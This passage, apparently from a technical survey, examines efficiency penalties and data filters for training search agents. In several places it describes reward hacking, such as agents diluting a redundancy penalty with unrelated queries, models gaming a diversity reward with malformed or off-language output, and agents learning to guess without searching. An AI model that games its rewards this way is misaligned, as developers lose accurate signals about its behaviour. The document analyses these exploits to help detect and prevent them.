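Lu and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect by training with and without it under the same settings. They tested checkpoints on 266 questions from BrowseComp, a set of web questions that take people hours to answer. With the penalty, the agent made about 14% fewer tool calls, and its accuracy late in training was about 20% higher. The accuracy gain must be relative, because the trained agent answers only 12.0% of these questions correctly. It is roughly two percentage points, or five questions, which is within the noise for one pair of runs. The drop in tool calls is probably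 more reliable because it is averaged over thousands of calls.

It's less clear what the agent stopped doing, because tool calls include opening pages as well as searching, and the ablation results don't show how similar the queries were. The agent may have stopped repeating queries, or it may have given up sooner. Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning raised the average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 36.3, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent over-searches.

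They also sampled eight answers to each question and kept the one that used the fewest calls. This raised accuracy from 12.0% to 24.8%, compared with 18.8% for a majority vote. Short attempts succeed more often, probably because the agent stops when it has found something convincing, so cutting a long attempt short wouldn't necessarily make it succeed.

### A larger penalty for the better query

Suppose the question is where the founder of Acme Corp was born, and the agent's first query is {founder, acme, corp}. The table compares four ways to continue. The advantages hold if one GRPO group contains all four trajectories and all four answers are correct.

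| Second query | Jaccard similarity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| {founded, acme, corp} | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.950 | −0.58 |
| {founder, acme, corp, birthplace} | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.925 | −1.35 |
| {paris, weather} | 0/5 = 0 | 1.000 | +0.96 |
| None | 0 by convention | 1.000 | +0.96 |

The first continuation only rewords the original query. The second is a query for the missing fact, but it loses more reward because it keeps all three original words, while the rewording changes one. An irrelevant query loses no reward. The weight of 0.1 has no effect on the advantages here, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If all four answers were wrong, every reward would be 1 lower and the advantages would be the same.

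The penalty works better when the first search reveals a name. An agent that has learned who founded Acme can search for that person's birthplace without reusing a word, as trajectory A does in the fragrance example. But trajectory B's redundant third query shares no words with its other queries, so B is not penalised either.

Averaging over pairs also lets an agent dilute the penalty by adding unrelated queries. An agent that sends the same query twice has *S* = 1. If it adds one unrelated query, only one of the three pairs matches and *S* drops to 1/3, so a wasted search cuts the penalty by two-thirds. A trajectory with 20 queries has 190 pairs, and one exact repeat among otherwise unrelated queries reduces the reward by only 0.0005. The penalty is therefore weakest in long trajectories, where an agent has the most opportunity to repeat itself.

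### SE-Search's count of valid queries

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Search*, count distinct queries instead of averaging their similarity. A query is valid if it has between 20 and 120 characters and is not too similar to the valid queries before it. They measure similarity by characters:

similarity = 2 × (total length of the matching segments) / (combined length of the two queries),

and the limit is 0.3. (The published pseudocode compares each query only with those already accepted, starting from an empty list, so read literally it would never accept a first query. The actual code presumably does.) With *N* valid queries, the query reward is

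- −max(1, *N*) if the answer is correct,
- min(5, *N*) if the answer is wrong.

The opposite signs are meant to encourage the agent to explore when it fails and search less when it succeeds. The weight on this reward starts at 0.01 and follows a cosine curve down to zero at step 150, about halfway through training. At the start, two valid queries lower the reward for a correct answer by 0.02 and raise the reward for a wrong one by the same amount.

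The rule has the side effect of slightly favouring repetition among correct answers. Since the count leaves out repeats, a correct trajectory loses 0.01 if it sends one query twice but 0.02 if it sends two different queries. The rule rewards variety only when the answer is wrong.

The character measure ranks the Acme queries in the right order. "Acme Corp founder" has a similarity of 0.94 to "Acme Corp founded" and 0.76 to "Acme Corp founder birthplace". But both are far above 0.3, so neither second query would count. The original query, at 17 characters, would be too short to count, although it would meet the minimum of 10 given in an appendix to the paper.

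One of the paper's trajectories shows how strict the limit is. The question is which film's director died earlier, *Kati Patang* or *A Thief In The Dark*. The agent searches for each director's name and then for each director's date of death. "Director of Kati Patang" and "Director of A Thief In The Dark" share their first 12 characters, which alone gives a similarity of 2 × 12 / (23 + 31) = 0.44. The two queries about dates of death are at least as similar, at 0.47. At most two of the four queries can count, although the agent needs all four to answer the question. The trained agent's queries have an average similarity of about 0.5, so many of its second queries probably fail the test.

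In the same trajectory, the agent found death dates of 2009 for the first director and 2011 for the second, then named the second director's film as the answer. This contradicts the agent's own evidence, but exact match counts it as correct because it matches the reference answer.

Fading the weight also has less effect under GRPO than it seems to. When the rewards in a group differ only in the query term, dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight, so the pressure from that term stays about the same until the weight is almost zero, then stops near step 150.

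Li and colleagues tested the length limits, the similarity limit and the query reward only together. Adding them to a 3B agent that already summarised its search results raised average exact match from 36.3% to 39.4% on samples from the seven usual test sets. About half of that gain came from Bamboogle, where the score rose by 11.1 points. Scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue rose by 5.0 and 4.3 points, and those on the other four sets changed by less than two. This test does not separate the effect of more varied queries from that of shorter ones, which could explain the gain just as well. The final agent's queries averaged about 50 characters, compared with about 90 for Search-R1.

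As the full SE-Search agent trained, its searches per question fell from 1.53 to 1.32 while its accuracy rose from 36% to about 41%. But it averaged only 1.54 searches on multi-hop questions, which have at least two hops, so it probably skipped some searches it needed.

### Harness-1's bonus for different tools

A "diversity" reward need not concern queries at all. *Harness-1*, the agent whose turn penalty starts at turn 20, collects a set of documents for another model to answer from. Its bonus depends on the number of different tools it uses, *n*:

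bonus = 0.15 × min(*n*/6, 1).

The tools include several kinds of search, opening a document, checking a claim against the text and editing the final set. Each different tool the model uses adds 0.025 to the reward, up to six tools. The turn penalty never exceeds 0.02, so trying another tool within that limit always adds more than the extra turn can take away.

Two training runs differed only in whether they used this bonus. Without it, the agent came to rely on a tool that runs up to five queries at once. The agent found many relevant documents but often failed to put the right ones in the final set. It went from using about 6 different tools per trajectory to about 3.5, and recall in the final set levelled off at about 0.53. With the bonus, the agent used about 4.3 different tools per trajectory and reached a recall of about 0.60.

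This comparison isolates the effect of the bonus, but with only one run with it and one without. It shows that the agent benefited from doing things other than searching, which gives little evidence about whether its queries should vary.

| Method | What it encourages | Was the diversity term isolated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive | Less word overlap between queries | Yes | About 14% fewer calls; accuracy up by roughly two points |
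| SE-Search | Short, distinct queries when the answer is wrong | No, tested as a bundle | Exact match up from 36.3% to 39.4% |
| Harness-1 | Different tools | Yes, but for tools | Final recall up from about 0.53 to 0.60 |

### Comparing meaning or results instead of words

Comparing queries by meaning would catch the Acme rewording, but it would probably also rate the useful refinement as very similar to the original query.

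Real trajectories show the same difficulty. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,482 trajectories from a research agent that used four search engines. The average cosine similarity was 0.657 between consecutive queries, 0.575 between queries further apart in the same trajectory, and 0.237 between queries from different trajectories. An agent that keeps to its question will write related queries, so penalising queries for having similar meanings partly penalises the agent for staying on topic.

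Overlap between the retrieved documents is closer to what the developer cares about. In the same trajectories, all ten results of the first search were new by definition, but an average of only 7.6 were new in the second search, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses the term "document novelty" for the share of results that earlier searches had not returned. By this measure, the Acme refinement scores well if "birthplace" brings up new pages, however many words it reuses. StepSearch's redundancy term is also based on the retrieved results.

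Novelty is also a flawed measure, because it depends on the search engine and would give the query about the weather in Paris a score close to 100%. That is why the earlier measure of new evidence counts only labelled documents.

A repeated document can still be useful. In another set of trajectories, Chen and colleagues recorded which documents the agent opened and found helpful. In 26.7% of cases, an earlier search had already returned the document, but the agent had skipped it. Penalising every repeated result would discourage the agent from going back to these documents.

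The developer can also deal with repeats in the search tool, without changing the reward. For that set of trajectories, the tool fetched 100 candidates, removed those it had already returned, showed the next ten and listed the removed titles separately. The ITER team then trained a search engine that reads the main question, the agent's reasoning and its earlier queries as well as the current one. With this engine, the same agent's success rate was 78.7% on one test set and 49.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 72.0% and 45.3% with an engine that read only the current query. A developer whose agent keeps getting the same pages should probably try changing the search tool before adding a diversity reward.

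### Ways to raise diversity without better queries

An agent can vary its queries without improving them. The easiest way is to add irrelevant words. Repeating {founder, acme, corp} gives a Jaccard similarity of 1, but adding {blue, guitar, 2019} to the repeat cuts it to 3/6 = 0.50. The agent can also drift off topic, or split one simple question into many small ones if the reward counts distinct queries.

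The clearest evidence about such exploits comes from text generation. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained language models to give varied responses to the same prompt. According to the paper, a model can exploit a reward for diversity alone by giving irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long responses, or by switching language. The version trained on diversity alone gave the most varied responses of all those tested but had the lowest accuracy. Adding the quality and diversity rewards together worked only moderately well. A low weight on diversity produced little variety, and higher weights reduced accuracy when the model was prompted for varied responses.

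The method that worked best gave a response credit for diversity only if its quality passed a threshold, which came from the original model's responses to the same prompt. Separate penalties covered length, language and format. It also scored each response by its distance from the *closest* alternative instead of its average distance from all of them. Scoring queries this way would stop an agent from hiding a repeated query among unrelated ones, as it can under DeepDive's average.

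Gating is harder to apply to a search agent, because the obvious gate is a correct final answer and agents probably repeat themselves most when they are failing. The Search-R1 agent that sent an identical query twice about a film named the wrong director, so a gated redundancy penalty would not have applied. One compromise is to gate any bonus for variety but penalise exact repeats whether or not the answer is correct, much as LexiHorizon has a separate penalty for repeated content.

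SE-Search deals with cruder exploits through a 120-character maximum, which limits padding, and a cap of five, which stops a failing agent from earning more by sending a sixth query. Neither prevents an agent from sending five short, aimless queries. To detect these, a developer can use two more measures from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. Query drift is the change in meaning between the first and last queries. Term adoption is the share of new query words that appear in documents the agent has already retrieved. High drift with low adoption suggests that the agent is wandering. In the fragrance example, "Britney" and "Spears" come from the first results, so adoption is high even though the topic has changed. The calculation should exclude words from the question, such as "birthplace", because a good query may introduce them at any point.

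Splitting a question into sub-queries needs a different safeguard. Petcu and colleagues average their rewards over the sub-queries, so an extra sub-query doesn't add to the total by itself, and their prompt asks for at most three. *ParallelSearch* (2025) rewards splitting only when the question has independent parts, such as a comparison of two people, and discourages it otherwise. It also penalises large numbers of search actions on questions that can be split. This is a more direct solution, but the developer has to know which training questions can be split.

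### A single query cannot repeat itself

A redundancy penalty can also penalise searching itself. DeepDive's formula divides by *T* − 1, so it is undefined for a trajectory with one query. The natural fix is to set *S* to 0, because there is no pair of queries to compare. An agent that searches once, or not at all, then gets the best possible diversity score.

Suppose every pair of queries in a trajectory has a similarity of 0.75. *S* is then 0 with one query and 0.75 with two or more. The whole penalty of 0.075 therefore falls on the second query, which a two-hop question needs, and the second search must raise accuracy by more than 7.5 points to be worthwhile. If the developer also subtracts 0.05 for each search, the threshold becomes 12.5 points for the second search but only 5 for the third. In a group where every answer is correct, normalisation removes the scale of the penalty, and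 the trajectories with one query get the highest advantage.

This probably mattered little for DeepDive, whose agent makes more than 30 calls on a typical BrowseComp question and is rarely close to stopping after one. It would matter much more on HotpotQA or MuSiQue. A developer who applies the same penalty to those questions could see fewer searches and less repetition only because the agent has stopped after the first hop.

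The penalty can also encourage more searching, because adding unrelated queries lowers the average in a trajectory that already contains repeats. The search count alone therefore can't show whether the penalty worked. A better check is whether, in trajectories with the same number of queries, the later queries bring in more new evidence than before.

A trajectory with fewer than two queries cannot repeat itself, which gives it an advantage under the penalty. A simple but untested fix is to give each such trajectory the average *S* of the other trajectories in its group. The penalty would still separate repetitive trajectories from varied ones.

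## Filtering training examples by step count and query variety

The criteria that shape a reward can also select the examples a model trains on. The simplest way to do this is rejection sampling, and the basic filter, which *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes, keeps every sampled trajectory with a correct answer. (In *WebGPT* (2021), about an early browsing agent, the same term means sampling up to 64 answers at the time of use and picking the best, with no fine-tuning.)

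An efficiency criterion then chooses among the correct trajectories. For the fragrance question, filtering for correctness keeps A and B, and selecting for the fewest searches keeps only A. The model learns to write A's two queries and then answer.

### Keeping the trajectory with the fewest searches

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleDeepSearcher*, had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, answer questions with live Google search, ten times per question. They then applied four filters:

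- **Format:** remove responses with mixed languages or malformed searches.
- **Reasoning length:** limit long reasoning and words such as "alternatively" and "wait".
- **Difficulty:** drop questions that the model usually answered correctly.
- **Search effectiveness:** of the responses left for each question, keep the one with the fewest searches.

This left 871 examples. The last filter is also supposed to favour more varied queries, but the procedure sorts responses only by number of searches. The pipeline's separate filter for "keyword diversity" applies to the questions, not to the agent's queries. So the results don't show what effect selecting for query variety would have.

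Sun and colleagues removed each filter in turn, retrained a 7B model, and tested it on GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. They used a model to grade the answers.

| Filter removed | Bamboogle (125 questions) | GAIA (103 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.9% |
| Format | 75.2% | 36.9% |
| Reasoning length | 74.4% | 30.1% |
| Difficulty | 70.4% | 32.0% |
| Search effectiveness | 73.6% | 35.0% |

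Without the preference for fewer searches, the model got four fewer answers right on Bamboogle and two fewer on GAIA, which could easily be noise. The difficulty filter seems to matter more, since removing it led to eight fewer correct answers on Bamboogle and five fewer on GAIA.

When QwQ-32B trained on its own filtered responses, its output became a third shorter, but its searches per question fell only from 2.39 to 2.33. The share of questions on which the correct answer appeared during the search stage rose from 68.0% to 71.3%. This is a small sign that its queries improved, and the improvement couldn't have come from copying a stronger model. However, all four filters were active at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

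A developer who wants to select for variety could compare Jaccard similarity only among correct trajectories with the same number of queries. Otherwise the filter would favour single-query trajectories, which have no other query to overlap with. Removing trajectories that repeat a query exactly is simpler, and loses little if another correct trajectory is available.

### Discarding the short trajectories instead

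Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, made the opposite choice. They kept correct trajectories of at most 32,000 tokens only if they contained more than five tool calls. Every trajectory for the fragrance question would fail this filter.

The reason is that their questions are difficult. They built a network of linked facts around rare entities, drew questions from parts of it and then blurred the details, so that an exact date might become "in the early 2010s". Some questions took OpenAI's o3 up to 40 tool calls. With browsing tools, o4-mini answered 47.3% of them, but it answered 90.2% of the questions used to train an earlier agent, WebDancer. More than half of WebDancer's training trajectories needed only two calls.

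When a model answers a two-hop question correctly after two search calls, it probably wrote two good queries, and a model that made six calls probably wasted some. On a question built to resist direct search, a correct answer after two calls suggests a guess or a shortcut. Even a legitimate short solution would give the model no practice at recovering from a failed query. A filter designed for one kind of question would therefore do harm if a developer applied it to the other.

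Li and colleagues do not test the five-call minimum separately, but they compare a 32B model trained to imitate the filtered trajectories before reinforcement learning with one that skipped the imitation step. The model that imitated the trajectories made many tool calls throughout reinforcement learning and ended up more accurate, especially on BrowseComp. The other model made more calls as it trained, but still far fewer. This suggests that a search habit learned from filtered examples can persist through later training with a reward that doesn't depend on the number of searches, although that training lasted only 50 steps.

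Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agent also sometimes makes several calls on apparently simple questions, and argue that many of these calls check an answer against a second source. The agent was the most accurate of the methods they tested on 200 short factual questions, but accuracy doesn't measure how many of its searches were unnecessary.

### When the shortest correct trajectory is a guess

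Keeping the shortest correct trajectory has a bias that a correctness filter alone doesn't have. Suppose a model guesses the answer to a type of question correctly 10% of the time without searching, and 8 of its 16 sampled trajectories don't search. The chance that at least one of those eight guesses is right is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57.

The filter always ranks a trajectory without searches above one with searches. On 57% of these questions, it therefore keeps a lucky guess as the training example, no matter how many of the other eight trajectories found the answer by searching.

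Suppose those other trajectories are right 70% of the time. Before training, the model's accuracy is 40%, the average of 10% and 70%. If fine-tuning makes the model search exactly as often as its examples do, and its skill at guessing and searching stays the same, the results are:

| Which correct trajectory the filter keeps | Share of examples without a search | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
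| One at random | about 11% | about 63% |
| The one with the fewest searches | 57% | about 36% |

In this example, the preference for fewer searches turns a large improvement into a loss. Sampling more trajectories makes this worse, because with 32 of them, half without a search, at least one guess succeeds on 81% of questions. Repeating the process also compounds the bias, because the trained model now skips the search in about nine of 16 attempts, which raises the share of lucky guesses to 61%.

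*DeepRAG* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) selects training examples in a way that is open to this bias. Its model splits a question into sub-questions and tries to answer each one both from memory and with a search. The procedure explores the resulting paths from fewest searches to most, and the first path with a correct final answer becomes the training example. Only the final answer is checked, so the individual steps can be wrong. If the question asks which of two films is older, a path made entirely of guesses will pass about half the time. A second training stage turns the chosen path into preferences, so a path of lucky guesses trains the model to prefer memory for every sub-question in it.

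With an 8B Llama model, DeepRAG still beat a prompted baseline with retrieval on four of five test sets. The exception was a set of time-sensitive questions, where its exact match score was 53.0% against the baseline's 55.5%. Relying too much on the model's memory would hurt accuracy most on such questions, which might explain the gap, but the gap is small and could have other causes.

The remedy is to accept an answer from memory only if several attempts without a search succeed. SAAS does this when it sets its penalties, and a filter can use the same test. With eight attempts, the chance of accepting an answer from memory is:

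| Correct attempts required | Model guesses right 10% of the time | Two possible answers, random choice | Model is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 64% | 99% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 14% | 80% |

Requiring four successes removes nearly all the lucky guesses in the first column and almost none of the answers the model knows in the last. Questions with two possible answers need a stricter threshold, which also rejects some answers the model knows. If a question fails the test, the filter should discard every trajectory without a search and choose among the rest.

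The same bias can then reappear one hop later. A model might find Britney Spears with one search and correctly guess her birthplace, and the filter would prefer that trajectory to trajectory A. Requiring several successes at every search count, not only at zero, would reduce this bias.

The closed-book test also has to use the model that will be trained. SimpleDeepSearcher's 7B model learned from the trajectories of a 32B model, which may have skipped a search because it could answer without it. If the 7B model skipped the same search, it would be guessing. Running the closed-book attempts with the 7B model would identify these cases.

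### Learning from better and worse trajectories

Rejection sampling discards the failed trajectories, although they contain useful information. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses them by training on pairs, each with a better trajectory *w* and a worse one *l* for the same question. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)]).

π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a trajectory, and π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can move from the reference. The loss falls as the better trajectory becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Lin and colleagues explain that DPO needs no separate reward model and can learn from stored trajectories, whereas PPO and GRPO need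 new trajectories from the current model.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *WebThinker*, trained a 32B research agent this way. They compare two trajectories by three rules, in this order:

1. If only one is correct, it is better.
2. If both are correct, the one with fewer tool calls is better.
3. If both are correct with the same number of calls, the one with much shorter output is better.

In the fragrance example, A and B each beat C and D, and A beats B. C and D form no pair because both are wrong. The preference for fewer calls therefore applies only between correct answers.

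DPO uses only the order within a pair, not the size of the difference. At the start of training, saving one tool call therefore counts as much as getting the answer right. The balance between efficiency and correctness depends on how many pairs of each kind there are. If four of eight trajectories are correct, they produce 16 pairs that differ in correctness and at most six that differ only in efficiency. If seven are correct, there are seven of the first kind and at most 21 of the second. Efficiency thus dominates on easy questions, much as it does in GRPO groups where every answer is correct.

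Pairs are less vulnerable to lucky guesses, however. Take one trajectory without a search, which is right with probability *p*₀, and one with a search, which is right with probability *p*₁. Under the WebThinker rules,

- the one without a search wins with probability *p*₀, since it has fewer calls whenever both are right;
- the one with a search wins with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₀).

With the earlier values of 10% and 70%, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.63. If training uses all such pairs, about six favour searching for every one that favours guessing, whereas the filter for the shortest trajectory mostly kept guesses. The results differ because wrong guesses now count against guessing.

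This protection disappears when the model is right about half the time from memory. With *p*₀ = 0.5 and *p*₁ = 0.9, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, so the pairs slightly discourage a search that would raise accuracy by 40 percentage points. A closed-book threshold helps here too. The developer can leave out pairs that favour answering from memory unless the model is reliably correct without searching.

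Training raised WebThinker's average accuracy on four sets of hard questions from 42.1% to 45.4%. The largest gain was on WebWalkerQA, which also supplied some of the training questions. On GAIA, the trained model answered only four more questions correctly. Li and colleagues did not test the tool-call rule separately, so the improvement may come entirely from the preference for correct answers.

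They did test whether new data helps. The 45.4% came from two rounds of training, in which the updated model produced new trajectories for new pairs. Training on a fixed set of pairs reached 43.2%. More rounds may add little. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (2025), which also used two rounds, describes gains that slow as rounds are added.

### ReasonRAG's discount for longer paths

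Preference pairs can also compare single steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, introduce ReasonRAG, which builds a tree of possible next steps for each question and scores each partial path by

(1/*k*) Σ *v*ᵢ × α^(*s*ᵢ),

where *k* is the number of simulated completions of the path, *v*ᵢ is the correctness of completion *i*, *s*ᵢ is its total number of steps and α is a constant of at most 1. To save time while building the tree, a model judge that has the reference answer estimates the correctness of partial paths, so the method doesn't have to run every completion.

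A step is a query, an extraction of evidence or an answer, so each search adds two steps. With an illustrative α of 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.90 without a search, 0.73 after one search and 0.59 after two. Two possible next steps form a pair if their scores differ by at least 0.01, so saving one search is enough to form a pair. Averaging over simulated completions makes a query's score less dependent on luck, but a direct answer leaves nothing to simulate, so a lucky guess still gets the highest score.

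GPT-4o produced the steps, which yielded 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions. Zhang and colleagues used them to train a 7B model and compared it with other ways of training the same model. The scores are average exact match over five test sets:

| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Imitating only the preferred steps | 23.9% |
| DPO on pairs of steps | 34.5% |
| Answer-only reinforcement learning, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
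| Answer-only reinforcement learning, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |

The second and third rows use the same preferred steps, so the large gap between them suggests that the rejected steps matter. Imitation alone made the model worse on PopQA and Bamboogle.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative. Doubling the number of questions raised the reinforcement learning score by more than ten points, so the smaller run had probably not trained enough. DPO also had the advantage of learning from GPT-4o. No run sets α to 1, so the results don't isolate the effect of the discount for longer paths.

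The model still used several searches despite the discount. When Zhang and colleagues varied the limit on retrieval rounds, the trained model's accuracy on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA peaked at three to five rounds. On PopQA, where one search is normally enough, it levelled off after two or three.

### Filtering or a reward term?

The main weakness of a filter is that its examples stay fixed while the model changes. If fine-tuning teaches the model to skip searches it needs, the stored trajectories won't show the new mistake. A reward handles this better because it scores what the current model does, so a wrong answer after a skipped search earns less. The model's knowledge can also change, as Tang and colleagues found, so examples chosen at the start may include searches that the model later doesn't need. WebThinker takes a middle course between a fixed filter and a reward by rebuilding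 the data between rounds.

A fixed set of examples limits the harm, however, because it doesn't create the continuing incentive to search less that the penalties created in the runs that collapsed. With only 871 examples, a developer can also read them all before training and check how many of the short trajectories are guesses.

Adjusting a filter also usually requires fewer new searches than adjusting a search penalty. SimpleDeepSearcher needed ten attempts per question, each with up to ten searches, but only once. The developer can then try another threshold on the same trajectories without running a new search. Changing a search penalty usually means another training run, with new searches at every step. Some filters do take extra work, though. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that labelling individual steps takes longer than collecting final answers, and a closed-book test adds several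 attempts per question.

None of these papers compares the two approaches by training one model on the same questions, once with a filter for fewer searches and once with a reward that penalises searches. Tang and colleagues' rejection-sampling baseline was less accurate and searched more than SAAS, but standard rejection sampling selects only for correct answers.

SimpleDeepSearcher comes closest, with two further training runs that both started from its fine-tuned 7B model:

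| Further training | Bamboogle | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.9% |
| DPO on about 875 pairs | 79.2% | 37.9% |
| REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE | 75.8% | 24.3% |

The reward in the last row was the F1 score, minus 2 if the output broke any of several rules, including a limit of eight searches. Training with it made the model's responses much shorter and reduced its correct answers on GAIA by about 13. But the DPO run took its better trajectories from a fine-tuned 32B model, while the reinforcement learning run used only the 7B model's own attempts. The two runs also used different criteria, and the DPO pairs weren't chosen to favour fewer searches. The result is a warning about this reward, but it doesn't show that filtering by search count is better than penalising searches.

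## Testing whether a trained model searches better or only less

Suppose two trained agents face the same 1,000 questions. Each can answer 400 of them from memory and needs to search for the other 600. Both average 1.0 search per question:

| | 400 questions answerable from memory | 600 questions that need search | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective agent | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Uniform agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

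If both agents made two searches per question before training, a developer could claim that training halved the number of searches for either agent. But the selective agent made only 40 searches on questions it could answer from memory, while the uniform agent made 400. The other 600 questions need 960 searches if 360 of them take two and 240 take one. The selective agent made 960 searches on these questions, and the uniform agent made 600, which is 360 too few.

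Five tests can distinguish agents that search better from those that only search less, and can trace where a saving came from. Each test needs a control model trained from the same starting point, on the same questions and with the same prompt, but without the efficiency penalty. Comparing the agent only with the untrained model would mix the penalty's effect with everything else the agent learned through reinforcement learning.

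### Splitting questions by closed-book success

The developer first runs both models on every question with search disabled, several times each. A question might count as known if six of eight attempts succeed and as unknown if none do, with the rest kept as a separate group. The developer then turns search back on and compares searches and accuracy within each group. If the penalised model searches less than the control, the likely explanations are:

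| Who knows the answer | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | It dropped searches it did not need | Its memory is less reliable when search is available |
| Only the penalised model | It memorised more facts | It trusts its new knowledge too much |
| Neither model | It gets more from each search, or dropped redundant ones | Search avoidance |

Both models need closed-book runs because training can change what a model knows, as Tang and colleagues found. A saving in the middle row is real, but it won't carry over to facts the model hasn't memorised.

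The same runs can test a claim that Wang and colleagues use to justify OTC. They argue that a model that relies on tools fails to develop its own reasoning, and they call this cognitive offloading. If they are right, the control should do worse than the penalised model when neither can search.

### Giving both models the same number of searches

If the penalised model searches less on unknown questions without losing accuracy, it may have learned to write better queries. To check, the developer fixes the number of searches at one, then two, then three. The surrounding program rejects any answer given before the last required search and removes the search tool after that search.

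If the penalised model is more accurate than the control at the same number of searches, it gets more out of each search. If they score the same, any advantage in normal use comes from choosing when to search. If the penalised model scores lower, it searches less skilfully than the control, even though a good average in normal use can hide this.

Retrieval recall helps show whether a trained model searches better. Higher recall means the queries find more of the evidence, while higher accuracy with unchanged recall suggests the model has become better at reading the results or stating its answer.

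Forcing a search puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, though. A model that has learned to answer immediately may submit the question unchanged as its query. The developer should also run the models with a maximum number of searches instead of a fixed number, and read some of the forced queries.

### Exchanging the queries

A more direct test of the queries, which needs no labelled documents, is to give them to another model. The developer records each model's queries and the passages they returned, then has both models answer from both sets of passages. With invented results:

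| | Control answers | Penalised model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Control's queries | 50% | 56% |
| Penalised model's queries | 52% | 59% |

The penalised model leads by nine points when each model answers from its own queries. Switching to the penalised model's queries adds two or three points, while switching to the penalised model for answering adds six or seven. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better reading and answering rather than better queries.

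On multi-hop questions, the developer has to swap the whole sequence of queries, because the second query depends on how the model that wrote it interpreted the first results. The answering model should get only the retrieved passages, since the reasoning that led to them may already contain the answer.

A model can also put memorized facts in its queries. If it has memorized where Britney Spears was born, its first query might be "Britney Spears McComb Mississippi". That query would return good passages for any model to read and would look like skilled query writing, but the strategy wouldn't work for a singer who wasn't in the model's training data.

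### Questions that memory cannot answer

To rule out answers from memory, the test can use facts that became public after the model's training data ended. The search engine has to cover these facts, and the prompt should state the current date so that the model can tell when a question is about something recent. A closed-book run should score close to zero, apart from lucky guesses. If the penalised model searches about as often as the control on these questions and is just as accurate, it probably searches less on other questions because it uses what it already knows. If it still searches less than the control and is less accurate, it has learned to avoid searching.

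The other way is to alter the corpus. A developer could change Britney Spears's birthplace from McComb, Mississippi, to Salem, Oregon, on every page of a fixed collection and then force both models to search. A model that answers "Salem" has used the retrieved passage. If it answers "McComb", it either failed to find the passage or ignored it, and the developer can tell which from the search log.

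This kind of alteration is a poor way to test whether a model searches when it should. If the model has memorized the real birthplace, nothing indicates that anyone has changed it, so skipping the search isn't a mistake. Renaming the perfume, the singer and the town in both the question and the corpus avoids the problem, because the model then has no relevant memory. Altered pages also reward a model for accepting whatever it retrieves, but on the open web it may be right to reject a page that contradicts a well-known fact.

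### Accuracy plotted against searches

The last test takes the most compute because it needs several training runs. The developer trains models with several penalty sizes, including zero, using several random seeds for each, and plots each model's accuracy against its searches per question. For comparison, the developer runs the unpenalised models with limits of one, two and three searches, which gives a curve without further training.

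If the penalised models lie on that curve, the penalty has achieved no more than a search limit would. If they lie above it, they get more correct answers from the same number of searches. If they lie below it, the limit would have been the better choice.

A less demanding test also uses random choice as the baseline. Switching search off for a random share of questions gives a straight line from a model's closed-book accuracy to its accuracy with full searching. An agent that chooses when to search better than chance should be above this line.

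Running several seeds matters because a small difference between single runs may be luck. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two averages of three runs each then has a standard error of √(2/3), or about 0.8 points, so a gap of less than about 1.6 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

### MMSearch-R1 and its penalty

In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of HiPRAG, ran versions of several of these tests. Their agent answers questions about pictures, such as who designed the aircraft in a photograph, and can make at most two searches. An image search, available only as the first step, submits the picture and returns five thumbnails with page titles. A text search takes a written query and returns summaries of up to five web pages.

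They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, using GRPO with eight attempts per question. The reward is

0.9 × accuracy × penalty factor + 0.1 × format,

where accuracy and format are each 0 or 1. The penalty factor applies if the agent searched at all, so a second search costs nothing extra. The penalty can discourage the agent from starting to search, but it gives no direct reason to stop after one.

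The sources conflict on the size of the factor. Wu, Deng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of *MMSearch-R1* puts it at 0.1. The published version has 0.9 in the main text and 0.1 in an appendix. The two readings produce very different rewards for well-formatted output:

| Answer | Factor of 0.9 | Factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, without searching | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, after one or two searches | 0.91 | 0.19 |
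| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The factor is almost certainly 0.9, and 0.1 is the share that the penalty takes away. The published paper includes an experiment with factors from 0.9 down to 0.6, and a later replication also used 0.9. With a factor of 0.1, a search would have to make a correct answer ten times as likely to be worth it, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that searches as often as this one does. (The published formula also swaps the weights on accuracy and format, which would make format worth 90% of the reward. The preprint's order, shown above, fits the format weight of 0.1 that both versions state.)

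### Balanced training data

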